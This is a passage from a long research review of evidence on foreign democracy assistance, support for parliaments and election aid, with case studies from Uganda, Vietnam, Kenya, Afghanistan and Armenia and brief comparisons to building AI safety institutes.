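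The kind of assistance that worked best also changed. In the 1990s it was aid for elections, civil society and the media, while the evidence on governance aid was inconclusive. From 2001 to 2014, only governance aid, which includes support for legislatures and anti-corruption work, was associated with gains in its own area. Governance is the category closest to setting up a public testing body, so this result would be encouraging if it were stable. The researchers did not consider it strong evidence that aid works better in one area than another.

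Assistance had less effect where the United States was also giving a lot of military aid, and where funding went up and down from year to year. Both findings held up despite the change of period, budget records and democracy score. The 2008 report estimated that funding was unstable enough to weaken the effect in about half of recipient countries.

### General aid, and aid that strengthens whoever is in power

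Stephen Knack (2004), in *Does Foreign Aid Promote Democracy?*, studied about a hundred countries that had received aid since 1975 and found that total aid had no effect on their democracy scores. The USAID studies also found no effect from American aid for purposes other than democracy. There is little reason to expect a vaccination programme, for example, to change who holds power, at least within a few years.

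Aid may strengthen whatever regime already exists, an effect known as amplification. *Does aid support democracy?* (Gisselquist, Niño-Zarazúa and Samarin, 2021), a review of the research, cites several studies, including Dutta and colleagues (2013), in which general aid propped up dictators and made established democracies more democratic. It also cites Nielsen and Nielson (2010), who found something similar for democracy assistance. A computer system that helps an honest election commission count votes can help a dishonest one track opposition districts. Autocrats can also accept the parts of an aid package that don't threaten them and refuse the rest.

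If amplification is common, a small positive average could hide large gains in some countries and damage in others. The evidence of amplification from democracy assistance is mixed. The 2018 USAID study found the largest effect in countries that were neither very democratic nor very autocratic. Amplification would instead produce large effects at both ends, in opposite directions.

### Better scores without better elections

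If assistance works by building institutions, those institutions should improve. Steele, Pemstein and Meserve (2020) tested this in *Democracy Promotion and Electoral Quality*. They used the 1990–2003 data and modelling approach of the original USAID study, but replaced its broad democracy scores with V-Dem's ratings of specific parts of an election.

They found no reliable link between democracy assistance and the accuracy of voter rolls, the independence or competence of the election management body, vote buying, other irregularities, or election violence. Only government intimidation declined. The broad scores still rose with assistance, as in the original study.

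In 45 cases, a large jump in assistance came just before a large jump in democracy. Ten were in eastern Europe after the Soviet collapse, and others included South Africa's transition in 1994, Eritrea's independence and the end of Sierra Leone's civil war. The countries in these cases received nearly 51 percent of all the democracy assistance in the data. In South Africa, it is much more plausible that USAID increased its budget because apartheid was ending than that the increase caused the transition.

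Steele and colleagues also tested whether assistance rose after a country became more democratic. They estimated a substantial but very uncertain increase, which disappeared when they counted only large improvements in democracy. They did not claim to have proved that donors favor countries that are already becoming more democratic.

The findings about institutions do not rule out an effect. The estimated effects of election money alone on election management bodies were positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Many of the ratings change only when a country holds an election, so a 14-year period contains few real observations. Still, the results weaken the earlier finding that election money improves elections. The index behind that finding combined political rights, competition between parties and women's political rights, and a country can improve on all three while its voter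 roll remains badly kept.

### What the whole literature adds up to

Gisselquist and colleagues searched for every quantitative cross-country study of aid and democracy from 1990 to 2020, including unpublished papers. Their search returned 145,861 results, and 91 studies met the criteria. A study that found a positive effect in one setting and a negative effect in another appears in both columns of the table.

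| | Studies | Positive | Negative | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All aid | 91 | 60 (66%) | 39 (43%) | 17 (19%) |
| General development aid | 64 | 39 (61%) | 30 (47%) | 13 (20%) |
| Democracy assistance | 32 | 26 (81%) | 9 (28%) | 5 (16%) |

Democracy assistance does better than general aid in this count, and the paper concludes that it usually helps. All five studies of technical democracy assistance, such as advisers and training, found a positive effect. This is the form closest to AI safety capacity building, but five studies is a small sample.

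A count like this gives careful and careless studies equal weight and ignores the size of the effects. Many of the studies also use the same aid records and democracy scores, so the 26 positive results are far from independent. About half of the 91 studies used instrumental variables to account for how donors choose recipients. The review left out field experiments within single countries, including those on election observers, and only six of its studies covered aid to legislatures and parties.

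Two of the reviewers then worked with Ana Horigoshi on new estimates for 148 low- and middle-income countries from 1995 to 2018. *Aid's impact on democracy* (Niño-Zarazúa, Horigoshi and Gisselquist, 2022) separates general development aid, a broad category of government and civil society aid, and a narrow category covering elections, legislatures and parties, civil society, the media and human rights. Only the narrow category had a fairly consistent effect. A 10 percent increase in this aid was associated with a rise of 0.14 points on V-Dem's 100-point index.

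For Afghanistan, the largest recipient of such aid in 2013–2018, this would have meant about $14 million more a year and a rise from 38.02 to 38.16. Even this estimate is uncertain, because the effect fell by about half and was no longer distinguishable from zero when the analysis also accounted for military spending and democracy in neighbouring countries, which reduced the sample from 132 countries to 102.

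The narrow types of aid were mostly associated with gains in the areas they targeted. Election aid was the exception under the study's preferred method, which fits the doubts about election administration. Human rights aid had a positive effect, unlike in the USAID studies, but the effect was measured on a different index, and it too faded with the two extra controls.

Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues also found that aid did more to help countries that were already becoming more democratic than to stop others from sliding back. This may be partly because donors chose to spend more in countries that were already democratizing. But the finding matters more now than it did in the 1990s, because more countries are sliding back.

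Similarly, the 2018 USAID study found that assistance had less effect in countries that were backsliding, which Finkel and colleagues defined as a substantial fall in the Electoral Democracy Index within one year or over consecutive years. Funders probably shouldn't expect assistance to reverse a decline.

### Is "what works?" the wrong question?

One objection to all this research is that an average effect is of little use to an official deciding whether to pay for advisers to one election commission, under one government, for perhaps four years. The result will depend on whether that government wants an honest count and whether the trained staff stay, and an average over 165 countries contains almost no information about either. It also doesn't show how assistance works, as Steele and colleagues found when the broad scores improved but the institutions did not. On this view, researchers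 should stop asking what works and ask how a particular kind of support works, for whom and under what conditions.

The objection is largely right about the design of individual projects. But findings about the conditions under which assistance works are often less reliable than the averages they are supposed to replace. The 2018 USAID study tested about a dozen conditions, and with that many tests a few will look important by chance. It found, for example, that assistance worked better in former French colonies. It also found, using newer data, that assistance worked better in ethnically homogeneous countries, whereas in 2008 the same team had found that it worked better in socially divided ones. A funder who had chosen countries based on the 2008 result would have had to change course after the 2018 one.

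Knowing the average effect also makes it harder to excuse failure. Without it, a donor can attribute every disappointing project to local circumstances and every success to good design. The cross-country record suggests a gain of a fraction of a point for $10 million, so anyone who promises much more bears the burden of proof.

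## Did support for parliaments leave stronger parliaments behind?

Support usually left parliaments better equipped, but evaluators seldom found that members then scrutinised their governments more closely. Few evaluators looked late enough to tell whether any improvement lasted.

### What donors provided

Early programmes mostly paid for facilities and technical capacity, such as a better-stocked library. According to *Legislative Strengthening Meets Party Support in International Assistance* (Burnell, 2009), donors later added help with procedures, especially in committees, and trained members to represent voters, make laws and oversee the government. Workshops and study visits remained popular ways to deliver this support.

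Each form of support has a theory of change, the steps by which it should lead to a better parliament. The last step usually depends on people the donor does not control.

| Support | Expected result | What the donor cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries, computers, websites | Members and citizens can find bills and records | A debate in which the information matters |
| Staff training | Clerks and researchers write better briefings | Staff who stay, and members who read the briefings |
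| Committee support | Committees hold hearings and question ministers | Ministers who turn up and answer |
| Study visits | Members bring home practices that work elsewhere | Members who keep their seats and can change the rules |
| Budget offices | Members get figures from someone other than the finance ministry | Access to government data, and the power to amend the budget |

Arne Tostensen and Inge Amundsen reviewed support for parliaments in *Support to Legislatures* (2010), written for the Norwegian aid agency Norad. They argue that a parliament cannot oversee a government that controls its money or decides when it sits. A well-trained budget committee can do little if the government gives it two days to read the budget.

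### What the evaluators found

*Impact of parliamentary and party assistance* (Hinds 2013), a review by a research helpdesk at the University of Birmingham, looked for rigorous evaluations of aid to parliaments and parties from the previous ten years. It accepted any systematic and transparent empirical method as rigorous and still found few studies. None was an experiment, and most relied on interviews, case studies and documents. Some counted attendance at a conference as an impact. *Mind the Gap* (Rocha Menocal and O'Neil 2012), a study for the Swedish aid agency, also found the evidence thin, partly because many programmes had no good record of what the parliament was like beforehand.

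According to Hinds, a USAID programme to support Azerbaijan's parliament ran an orientation for new members, improved the website, supported two public hearings on disability and social services, and set up 125 offices for members' assistants. But the evaluators found that the parliament still had little independence from the executive and that citizens' understanding of it had not changed. An assessment of 46 European Commission parliamentary support programmes from 2000 to 2009 found little evidence of stronger institutions. In Senegal, one of its two case studies, the finance committee had better working conditions, but parliamentary oversight had hardly improved.

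Niger and Benin had better results under a UNDP programme. Committees in Niger examined more bills, and members proposed more amendments and put more questions to ministers. Benin's parliament handled the 2006 budget better and opened more commissions of inquiry. Most evaluators could not report such changes in what parliaments did. But this evaluation was done midway through the programme and had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much UNDP contributed to the changes.

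Counts of parliamentary activity can also mislead. Tostensen and Amundsen point out that a parliament may pass many laws because it works efficiently or because it approves whatever the government sends. In Angola, women's share of seats rose from 15 to 37.3 percent, but in their view this mainly added backbenchers from the ruling party. Their synthesis relied on interviews, existing studies and a small survey of donors. They did no fieldwork and acknowledged that they could not independently assess the effects of aid. Their advice to adapt to local politics and stay for a decade or more is therefore closer to practitioners' considered opinion than to a tested finding.

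Evaluators followed the Westminster Foundation for Democracy more closely than most. The British government gave it £16.5 million over three years from 2012 and paid for an evaluation to run alongside. At the midpoint, *Impact Evaluation of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD)* (Deveaux and Burban, 2014) examined 29 programmes in five countries, including five of the foundation's eleven parliamentary programmes. It found little evidence that members of parliament had become better at reviewing bills, monitoring spending or representing voters. Members of a Balkan network said they valued meeting their counterparts but could not give an example of using what they had learned. They were keen to act but lacked technical advice once back at work. In Kenya, the evaluators thought the curriculum was too theoretical for officials who were trying to set up new county governments.

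A year later, Hext and Deveaux's *Evaluation of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD)* was much more positive. It covered twelve programmes in the same five countries and rated the foundation's main goal, more effective and accountable parliaments and parties, as "achieved". It credited the foundation with contributing to new laws in Morocco and Bosnia and to changes in local budgets in Kenya. But it also found that the foundation was still more concerned with delivering activities than with what parliaments did afterwards, and recommended that it plan its exits from the start. The evaluation had no comparison group, so its larger claims, such as a faster coalition agreement in Bosnia, are hard to verify. It gives stronger evidence that the foundation changed how it worked, moving from workshops towards coaching and longer relationships, than that it changed the five countries' political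 systems.

The International Development Committee of the UK House of Commons completed an inquiry into support for parliaments in 2015. It highlighted how little the organisations in this field shared what they knew. Its recommendations were more contentious. The Developmental Leadership Program's *Parliamentary strengthening: our verdict on the International Development Committee report* objected that the committee had contrasted the supposed merits of Westminster-style government with the supposed faults of presidential systems to steer work towards Westminster-based organisations. As a British body, the committee was not a neutral judge of whether British institutions are the best teachers. It cited the World Bank for the view that parliamentary systems control corruption better, but other research finds the opposite.

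The foundation later helped parliaments check what laws had achieved once in force. Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Evaluation of WFD's work on post-legislative scrutiny 2017-2022* is also favourable, judging this work relevant and well suited to parliaments new to the practice. Such scrutiny is a narrower task than strengthening a whole parliament, and an evaluator can more easily tell whether a committee has done it.

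### Why the gains were small

Some programmes failed for simple reasons. On the Oxford politics blog OxPol, Susan Dodsworth describes an organisation that held its training for members of parliament in Timor-Leste in English and Portuguese, although many of the members were native Tetum speakers who were fluent in neither language. More often, the training was adequate but the trainees left or had little reason to use it.

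Dodsworth and Nic Cheeseman, in a policy paper for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, report that elections in some developing countries commonly replace three-quarters of a parliament. A donor that trains members just before such an election loses most of its investment. The usual answer is to train permanent staff, who stay from one parliament to the next and keep its institutional knowledge. But a clerk who has learned to analyse a budget also becomes more valuable to banks, ministries and other donors, and few parliaments can match their pay.

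Members who stay may have little to gain from scrutinising the government. Burnell describes members whose voters expect them to bring home money and services, which leaves less time for committee work. A ruling-party member who exposes a minister may also lose the party's support. Governments can regard even technical help as a challenge, particularly where one party dominates. Mcloughlin's 2008 review, *Lessons learned on parliamentary strengthening*, found that parliamentary programmes had been suspected of political intrusion.

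Projects are also short. Parliaments typically sit for four or five years, and Tostensen and Amundsen recommend supporting a parliament for at least two terms and preferably three. Yet three-year grants counted as a shift to longer-term work when the Westminster Foundation for Democracy received them in 2012, and a project of that length may end before the members it trained have voted on three budgets.

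### Publishing members' records in Uganda

If members of parliament have little reason to scrutinise the government, a donor can try to give them one by telling voters what their members do. Humphreys and Weinstein (2012, *Policing Politicians*) tested this idea in Uganda between 2006 and 2011 with the Africa Leadership Institute, a non-profit in Kampala.

The institute graded members each year on their work in full sessions, in committees and, in some years, in their constituencies. Researchers based the grades on attendance books, transcripts and visits to members' districts. The average member attended 23 of 87 sitting days in one year, and 40 members never spoke. The grades were simple but reasonably accurate. The score for full sessions correlated at 0.41 with members' ratings of one another, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

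The institute published every member's grades nationally, so the experiment varied how much of this information reached voters. In December 2007 the institute told members that a lottery had picked 147 of them for workshops in their home areas before the 2011 election. A typical workshop lasted four hours and drew about 120 people, who received scorecards in local languages that used pictures instead of numbers. The member could attend and reply. If the prospect of facing voters with a bad grade makes members perform better, the 147 should have performed better than the others.

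The workshops did not measurably improve members' performance. In the latest scores, members picked for workshops scored 4.7 percentile points lower than other members on full sessions, 2.3 points lower on committees and 1.1 points higher on constituency work, but none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. The workshops also did not strengthen the link between a member's grades and the chance of re-election. In the month before the election, the institute delivered nearly 60,000 leaflets to selected polling areas, but voting there did not change.

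Interviewers in a 2008 survey of 4,300 people took some of them through the scorecard, and those people tended to change their opinion of their member of parliament in line with its grades. When researchers interviewed some of the same people again in 2011, the scorecard had made no difference to how they said they had voted.

Members also had ways to weaken the message. They attended about a quarter of the workshops and sent a representative to another half. Some told local officials not to cooperate or sent the police to stop a workshop. Workshops were held for 119 of the 147 members, and some of the others were missed because of money and logistics. People in the workshop areas were more likely to have heard of the scorecard, but they did not generally know more about their member's performance. Humphreys and Weinstein think politicians may have neutralised the information by giving their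 own account of it.

There was also weak evidence of harm, though it was no weaker than the evidence of benefit. Households in workshop constituencies were about 8 percentage points less likely to have piped or borehole water, perhaps because members had put their effort into what the scorecard measured. Of seven measures of public services, only this one and people's general rating of services were clearly worse in those constituencies.

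An earlier pilot had looked much more promising. Members exposed to the scorecard were 50 percent more likely to take part in later sessions, and others cited this as evidence for transparency. A funder who had expanded the programme because of the pilot would have been disappointed.

Scorecards did work in some Ugandan local governments. *Information Dissemination, Competitive Pressure, and Politician Performance between Elections* (Grossman and Michelitch, 2018) describes a similar experiment, run over several years in 20 districts, in which constituents of randomly chosen politicians received scorecards early in the term. Grossman and Michelitch found that these politicians performed better afterwards and secured more development projects, but only in competitive constituencies. In the national election the median winning margin was 19 points, so most members of parliament had little to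 fear from a bad grade. Similarly, a poor test result published by an AI safety institute may change little if the company or ministry responsible has nothing to lose.

### Publicity made some Vietnamese delegates more cautious

Vietnam is a one-party state, so voters cannot replace the ruling party. Donors had begun to fund transparency projects in such countries, hoping that journalists and campaigners could apply the pressure that voters apply elsewhere. *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) tested this idea in Vietnam's National Assembly, where delegates can question ministers.

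The researchers worked with VietnamNet, a prominent online newspaper. They randomly chose 144 of 463 delegates and gave each a web page, which they updated throughout a session. The page had debates, transcripts of the delegate's questions and a scorecard. On average, these delegates performed no differently from the others.

The effect seemed to depend on how many people could read the pages. In provinces where about 8 percent of people had internet subscriptions, as in the two largest cities, delegates with a page asked fewer questions and criticised ministers at least 12 percent less than comparable delegates without one. Delegates with a page were also 10 percent less likely to win re-election in 2011, mainly because officials had declined to renominate them or had moved them to districts that were harder to win. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters had punished them.

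Malesky and colleagues explain this by the purpose an assembly serves in a one-party state. Leaders want to hear complaints, but in a controlled setting that hides disagreement from the public. When a complaint appears on a popular website, it embarrasses them, and the delegate who made it has reason to keep quiet next time.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the experiment's design suggests. The experiment randomized which delegates got a web page, but not how many internet users their provinces had. Delegates from Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City differ from rural ones in many ways, any of which might make them react differently to publicity. Malesky and colleagues describe the later results as more speculative, and Anderson disputes their negative conclusion in *Sunshine works*, a World Bank working paper. The finding that publicity did not improve the average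 delegate's performance depends least on assumptions.

Giving delegates information privately had a different effect. In a later experiment in the same assembly, two of the original researchers and two colleagues gave some delegates information about citizens' views before a 2018 debate. According to the AEA RCT Registry, these delegates prepared more than a control group and were more likely to speak, although the evidence on what they said was mixed. Delegates seem to have used information that helped them do their job without exposing them to punishment.

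### A research unit and a budget office that members wanted

Jordan's parliament is one of the better cases. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy was helping it plan a research unit, which still had no finished business plan when evaluators visited in February 2014. By the next visit, in January 2015, the parliament could produce its own evidence-based analysis of legislation for the first time.

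The most durable results in Hext and Deveaux's sample had several things in common. Recipients had accepted the advice and taken charge of how they received it. The foundation had worked with them for years through local staff who understood the politics and had authority to act on it. Those staff had aimed to change what the institution did rather than complete a list of activities.

Jordan's unit did its job, which is the first test of a durable institution. The evaluators could not yet know whether it would survive, because they visited before the three-year programme ended. Their view that such results would "most likely" last was a forecast. A list drawn from successful cases also does not show what caused the success. A parliament that already wanted to change would be more likely both to take charge of the advice and to keep the unit. An earlier review of aid to African parliaments,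 cited by Hinds, found that projects did better in parliaments that were already "reform-minded".

Zambia is an example of early demand for parliamentary support. In 2013, consultants designing an EU-funded programme there reported that senior parliamentary staff had "essentially driven" the design of its parliamentary part. One aim was to help set up a parliamentary budget office, and Dodsworth wrote that even a short conversation with a Zambian MP showed that the office was a top priority.

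Members have a clear reason to want a budget office, because it helps all of them every year on a known date, including ruling-party members looking for money for their districts. This suits the incentives Burnell describes, while most training encourages members to act against them. The Serbian parliament also received help from a Westminster Foundation for Democracy network with a budget office, but the network did not draw on what the foundation had learned from research centres elsewhere.

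Members' enthusiasm is weaker evidence that an office will survive than that it will open. The office may lose the support of the majority that asked for it after its first unwelcome forecast. Permanent posts funded from a budget that parliament controls would be a stronger sign, since the office could then outlast both the donor and the members who first wanted it. Tostensen and Amundsen's point about parliaments also applies to such an office, which will struggle to contradict the finance ministry if it depends on the ministry for its money.

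### One issue or the whole institution?

By the late 2000s, reviewers were advising donors to organise support around a specific issue, such as HIV or the budget, instead of strengthening a parliament in general. Mcloughlin listed the success of issue-based work among the common lessons in agencies' own reviews. Members have a reason to attend a session on their district's water supply, and may also learn how to run a hearing.

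Dodsworth and Cheeseman tested this advice against internal reports, external evaluations and staff interviews from the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, mainly covering eleven parliamentary programmes between 2012 and 2015. They concluded that issue-based support more easily wins local commitment and produces quick results that a donor can claim, but its gains may be shallow if members solve the problem without adopting the procedure. Institution-wide support builds basic skills that can last longer, but people who benefit from the existing arrangements can block it more easily, and participants may lose interest.

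In Kyrgyzstan, the foundation first drafted rules for committee hearings in the regions and trained staff to run them. Some participants found this procedural work boring, and several other large programmes were competing for their time. The foundation then used the hearings to take up local problems, including the water supply in Naryn province. This gave members who had called civil society groups "spies" or "grant-eaters" a practical reason to deal with them.

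In Province Orientale, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, procedural training needed no such help. The provincial assembly was new and other donors had largely ignored it, and a programme manager recalled that "Everything was big for them." A smaller part of the programme brought women members together with women from civil society, and they chose their own issue, the position of women in traditional chieftaincies. The women members became noticeably more active and confident.

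An issue can also attract people without changing an institution. In the Middle East and North Africa, the foundation helped women members of parliament and campaigners from eleven countries form a coalition against domestic and other violence. The coalition drafted a model law and drew attention to a subject that many people in the region considered private, but it struggled to turn the model into national laws.

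Dodsworth and Cheeseman recommend starting with support for the institution where a parliament is young, and with specific issues where it is older and has already had many donors. They add that working on an issue can help members cooperate across ethnic or religious divisions, but may make a donor look partisan where parties divide over policy. Eleven programmes run by one organisation are too few to establish these rules, and the Kyrgyz case fits more than one of them. That case does support the simpler conclusion that the two approaches work better in sequence than alone.

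The choice is not always made on the merits. One of the foundation's programme managers said of issue-based work, "It might not be the right thing, but it's what funders want." A solved water problem looks good in a report, and a donor can record it before the grant ends. Whether the committee still holds hearings ten years later is more important, but the donor will have stopped reporting on the grant by then.

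## Did support for elections last, and did observers make them more honest?

Outside support helped many countries hold elections that would otherwise have gone much worse, but their election commissions usually needed similar help the next time. Observers reduced cheating at the places they visited, but some of it moved elsewhere, and governments learned to do more of it before polling day.

### Elections delivered, little capacity left behind

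Annual aid for elections from all donors rose from $75 million in 2002 to $728 million in 2010, then fell to $353 million in 2016, according to *Promoting electoral integrity through aid*, a study by Luca Uberti and David Jackson for the anti-corruption research centre U4. The United Nations alone assisted 36 percent of the world's national elections between August 2007 and December 2012, according to Lührmann in *Enhancing Electoral Integrity*.

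The UK spent £197 million on elections in 26 countries between 2001 and 2011, £140 million of it through UNDP. For its *Evaluation of DFID’s Electoral Support through UNDP*, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), which scrutinises British aid, sent a team to Malawi and Burundi and reviewed the files on Bangladesh and Afghanistan. All four countries had held their elections, and ICAI thought the quality would have been significantly lower without the aid. Burundi held five elections in about three months with little violence, not long after a civil war.

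The reviewers were much less positive about the lasting effects. National staff had learned from working beside foreign experts, and some laws and counting procedures had improved, but the reviewers called these gains "islands of achievement". They doubted that the commissions in Burundi and Malawi could run another election without a similar amount of outside help, and they found no lasting effect on the Malawian commission's ability to run elections.

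UNDP's evaluation office reached a similar conclusion about the agency's work. UNDP (2012) covered about $2.2 billion of assistance to 83 countries between 1999 and 2011, with case studies of 11. It found that electoral commissions had become more professional and elections more credible, but mainly at the technical level. About half of the projects were presented as supporting the whole period between elections, but many of those still concentrated on polling. UNDP also delivered high-tech systems in about 55 percent of the countries it assisted, and some of those countries could not keep the systems running without more foreign money or expertise.

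The exceptions were projects in which advisers trained commission staff instead of doing the work for them. Those commissions gradually took over the work and needed less technical help, but their governments largely determined whether they became financially independent.

The Swedish government's Expert Group for Aid Studies later commissioned a broader study. *Supporting Elections Effectively* (Pearce Laanela, Alihodžić and colleagues, 2021) drew on more than 80 policy documents and evaluations, a survey of 90 people in the field and 22 interviews. It found that donors had agreed on sound principles, such as local ownership and early planning, but often did not follow them. The similarity of the three reviews' findings is weaker evidence than it seems, because the British and UNDP teams exchanged information while they worked, and Therese Pearce Laanela was on the UNDP team before she led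 the Swedish study. She and her colleagues, who work in election assistance themselves, also acknowledge that their study mainly reports what practitioners believe.

### How fast the gains faded

Uberti and Jackson provide a check that does not depend on practitioners' opinions. They used 13 of V-Dem's expert ratings to measure the quality of 502 national elections in 126 countries between 2002 and 2015, and looked at whether each country's elections improved when it received more aid than usual.

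Support for elections was associated with slightly better elections. For a country receiving the average amount, an extra $1 million in an election year was associated with a gain of 0.66 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely election quality varies across countries. Uberti and Jackson (2020) estimated in *Does Aid Promote Electoral Integrity?*, the journal version of the study, that an extra $1 million every year would eventually produce a gain of 1.4 percent of a standard deviation. At that rate, a gain of a tenth of a standard deviation would take a permanent increase of about $7 million a year, and probably more because each additional dollar had less effect. In countries with incomes above about $4,000 a person, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

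Only about 32 percent of an improvement carried over to the next election. At that rate, about 10 percent would remain after two elections and 3 percent after three. But the 32 percent estimate is probably too low, so the gains may fade more slowly. The method compares each election with the country's own average, and the data contain about four elections per country. With so few elections, one unusually good one raises the average and makes the following ones look worse. This problem is well known in studies with few observations per country.

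Aid had the largest effect on ratings of irregularities on polling day. Election commissions also became somewhat more independent of the government, which Steele and colleagues had not found for American aid in 1990–2003. Both studies found less government intimidation. Neither could measure whether staff stayed at individual commissions.

### Why money that peaks before polling day builds few permanent skills

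Elections need a lot of temporary labour and equipment, so some peak in spending is unavoidable. But an election commission's skills depend on the work it does between elections, such as updating the voter register, reviewing the last election, training managers and settling rules before parties start disputing them. Aid mostly arrives later, when an election is near. Recipients in the Uberti and Jackson data received an average of $2.8 million a year in election aid, and $5.6 million in election years.

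Late money also changes what advisers do. With six months to go, an adviser who could teach a procurement officer to run a tender will probably run it herself, because late ballot papers are a more urgent problem than an untrained officer. When her contract ends after the vote, the commission still cannot buy ballot papers without her. If the project also paid the commission's best local staff, they may leave too. At the next election, the commission is weak and time is short, so donors have a reason to bring the advisers back.

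Some donors wait for a political agreement before they commit, and few want to be first to pay. An interviewee in the Swedish study said that "the money doesn't turn up until it's too late" for serious long-term work. In Malawi, civil society groups told ICAI's reviewers that funds for voter education arrived only after election day and had to be returned. Donors and recipients may also want different things. When Pearce Laanela and colleagues asked what mattered most, donors emphasised acceptance of the results, the organisations delivering aid ranked stable and trusted electoral commissions highly, and people in the recipient countries emphasised broad participation. A donor mainly concerned that the loser accepts defeat has little reason to pay for training two years later.

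In 2005, specialists proposed a remedy called the "electoral cycle approach", under which support continues between elections. Most large donors endorsed it. Spain funded a UNDP programme to spread the approach, and by 2013 the programme had trained about 4,000 officials, activists and UNDP staff. But Spain cut its contribution after the financial crisis.

However, staff at the UN's Electoral Assistance Division, which decides whether the UN will help with an election, told ICAI's reviewers that longer engagement did not build more capacity and made electoral commissions dependent. Uberti and Jackson's results give this view some support, since aid spent two years before an election had no appreciable effect on its quality. But donors spent much less in those years, and ratings of a single election may not capture lasting benefits of early spending, such as a trained manager who still works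 at the commission ten years later.

Bangladesh is the best case for starting early. UNDP began working with the country's election commission several years before the 2008 election, and from 2005 it spent about $4.6 million a year on laws, management and a training institute for officials. It kept this money separate from the larger sums it later raised for voter registration. The commission registered 81.1 million voters, turnout reached 87 percent, and observers judged the election the fairest since 1991. ICAI still expected the commission to need help and thought its reforms could be reversed. Training could not protect the commission from changes to the rules around it. In 2011 parliament abolished the neutral caretaker governments that had overseen elections, and in 2014 the main opposition boycotted the vote, leaving more than half of the seats uncontested.

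### Kenya bought the technology twice

Kenya's 2007 election ended in violence that killed more than a thousand people and, by the finance minister's estimate, cost the economy $1 billion. An official inquiry led by the South African judge Johann Kriegler found the voter register and the counting of results badly flawed. In response, Kenya created a new election commission and invested heavily in technology. Foreign donors contributed advisers, training and some equipment, while the Kenyan government paid most of the cost, partly by borrowing.

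For the election of March 2013, Kenya's electoral commission registered voters by fingerprint and bought electronic devices to identify them at polling stations. It also planned to send provisional results by mobile phone. Registration worked reasonably well. Many of the identification devices failed on election day, some because their batteries ran out in schools without electricity, and officials used paper lists instead. The results system broke down after fewer than half of the polling stations had reported, and a programming error had multiplied the number of rejected ballots by eight. Uhuru Kenyatta avoided a second round by about 8,000 votes in a manual count. The Supreme Court upheld the result.

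In 2017 the commission tried again with about 45,000 tablets that identified voters and transmitted results. The election cost roughly $500 million, or about $25 per registered voter. Chris Msando, the official in charge of the technology, was tortured and murdered about a week before the vote. The tablets identified most voters, but the commission declared Kenyatta the winner before it had received all the signed result forms from polling stations. It also did not fully comply when the Supreme Court ordered it to open its servers to inspection. On 1 September the court annulled the election by four votes to two because the commission had not followed the constitution and the law. The opposition boycotted the repeat vote, and Kenyatta won 98 percent on a turnout of about 39 percent.

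Kenya's 2022 election went better, largely because the commission made the count public. It put photographs of the result forms from more than 46,000 polling stations on a website, where parties, journalists and anyone else could add them up. William Ruto won by about 233,000 votes. Four of the seven commissioners rejected the result but could not convincingly explain what was wrong with it, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously. The technology mattered, but so did the court, which had already annulled one election for lack of transparency. Donors had not paid for the court's independence or its willingness to use it.

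The commission chair's term ended in January 2023, and the other commissioners had left or soon did. Political disputes and court cases delayed their replacements until July 2025. Permanent staff kept the offices open, but without commissioners they could not hold by-elections, and the country missed its deadline for reviewing constituency boundaries. Kenya's proposed AI safety institute could also be left without leaders if politicians control their appointment.

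Equipment was also a poor investment elsewhere. In Malawi, officials damaged delicate computers used for voters' photographs by carrying them in the back of uncovered vehicles. ICAI's reviewers thought UNDP had little incentive to argue for simpler systems, because it drew up budgets mainly to raise money. Interviewees in the Swedish study also described donors pressing recipients to buy from the donor country's suppliers.

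### Afghanistan's commissions started again each time

Afghanistan's 2004 presidential election cost more than $190 million, or about $23 for each of the 8.1 million votes, according to the ACE Project, an online library on election management. Nearly 40 percent of the money went to registering a population of unknown size. The total excludes security, which 26,000 foreign soldiers were in the country to provide. Darnolf points out in *Cost of Registration and Elections in Afghanistan* that countries that have not voted for decades must rebuild their election authority's infrastructure and explain the process to voters.

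After the 2005 parliamentary election, Afghanistan's government set up a permanent Independent Election Commission. This was the time to train its staff, but the election had cost more than planned and left an $11 million shortfall, which delayed both UNDP's new support programme and the commission's own funding. Several good employees left, according to the ACE Project's *Afghanistan an electoral management body evolves*.

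The United States and other donors had invested almost $500 million by 2009, when the Afghan government first managed an election directly, according to *Strategy and Resources Needed to Sustain Afghan Electoral Capacity* (2009), an audit by SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction. UNDP managed £241 million for the 2009 and 2010 elections. ICAI reports that those elections saw widespread accusations of fraud, a turnout of about 40 percent, and the annulment of 20 percent of votes. The election commission applied some lessons from 2009 in 2010, and the annulments suggest that its fraud checks had some effect.

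The improvements did not build up from one election to the next. Afghans had received about 20 million voter cards by 2014, far more than there were eligible voters. That year's disputed presidential run-off led to a UN-supervised audit of every ballot box and a power-sharing deal between the rivals. The election commission introduced fingerprint devices for the 2018 parliamentary election at a few weeks' notice. Many polling stations opened late or had no working device, voting ran into a second day, and final results for Kabul took more than six months. Darnolf (2019), writing for the United States Institute of Peace, treated the commission's performance as an institutional failure. An Afghan court later sent members of the two electoral commissions to prison for abusing their positions.

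In 2021, SIGAR concluded that improvements to Afghan elections had never lasted beyond an electoral cycle, after which most donor support receded. An American embassy official told its researchers that some of the greatest successes were in preventing something worse, such as a cancelled election. In December 2021, the Taliban government dissolved both the election commission and the complaints commission, according to a news report listed by Afghan War News.

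Training could not have saved the commissions from the Taliban, so their abolition is weak evidence of the aid's quality. The commission's earlier record is more informative, because it struggled with registration and fraud in every election while donors were spending heavily and a friendly government was in power. War made this work harder, so Afghanistan is a poor guide to what similar aid would achieve in a peaceful country.

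### Observers in Armenia

Election observation is easier to study than support for an election commission because observers visit only some polling stations, so researchers can compare those with the others. *Impact of election assistance* (Rao, 2013) found that donors had mostly evaluated election aid with qualitative or mixed methods, and that a smaller group of experiments and similar studies included work on international observers.

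*The Observer Effect in International Politics* (Hyde 2007) used Armenia's 2003 presidential election as a natural experiment. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which monitors elections in its member states, gave each team of observers a list of polling stations. The staff who wrote the lists did not choose stations based on politics or expected fraud, so visited and unvisited stations should have been similar on average. Hyde compared the official results from the two groups.

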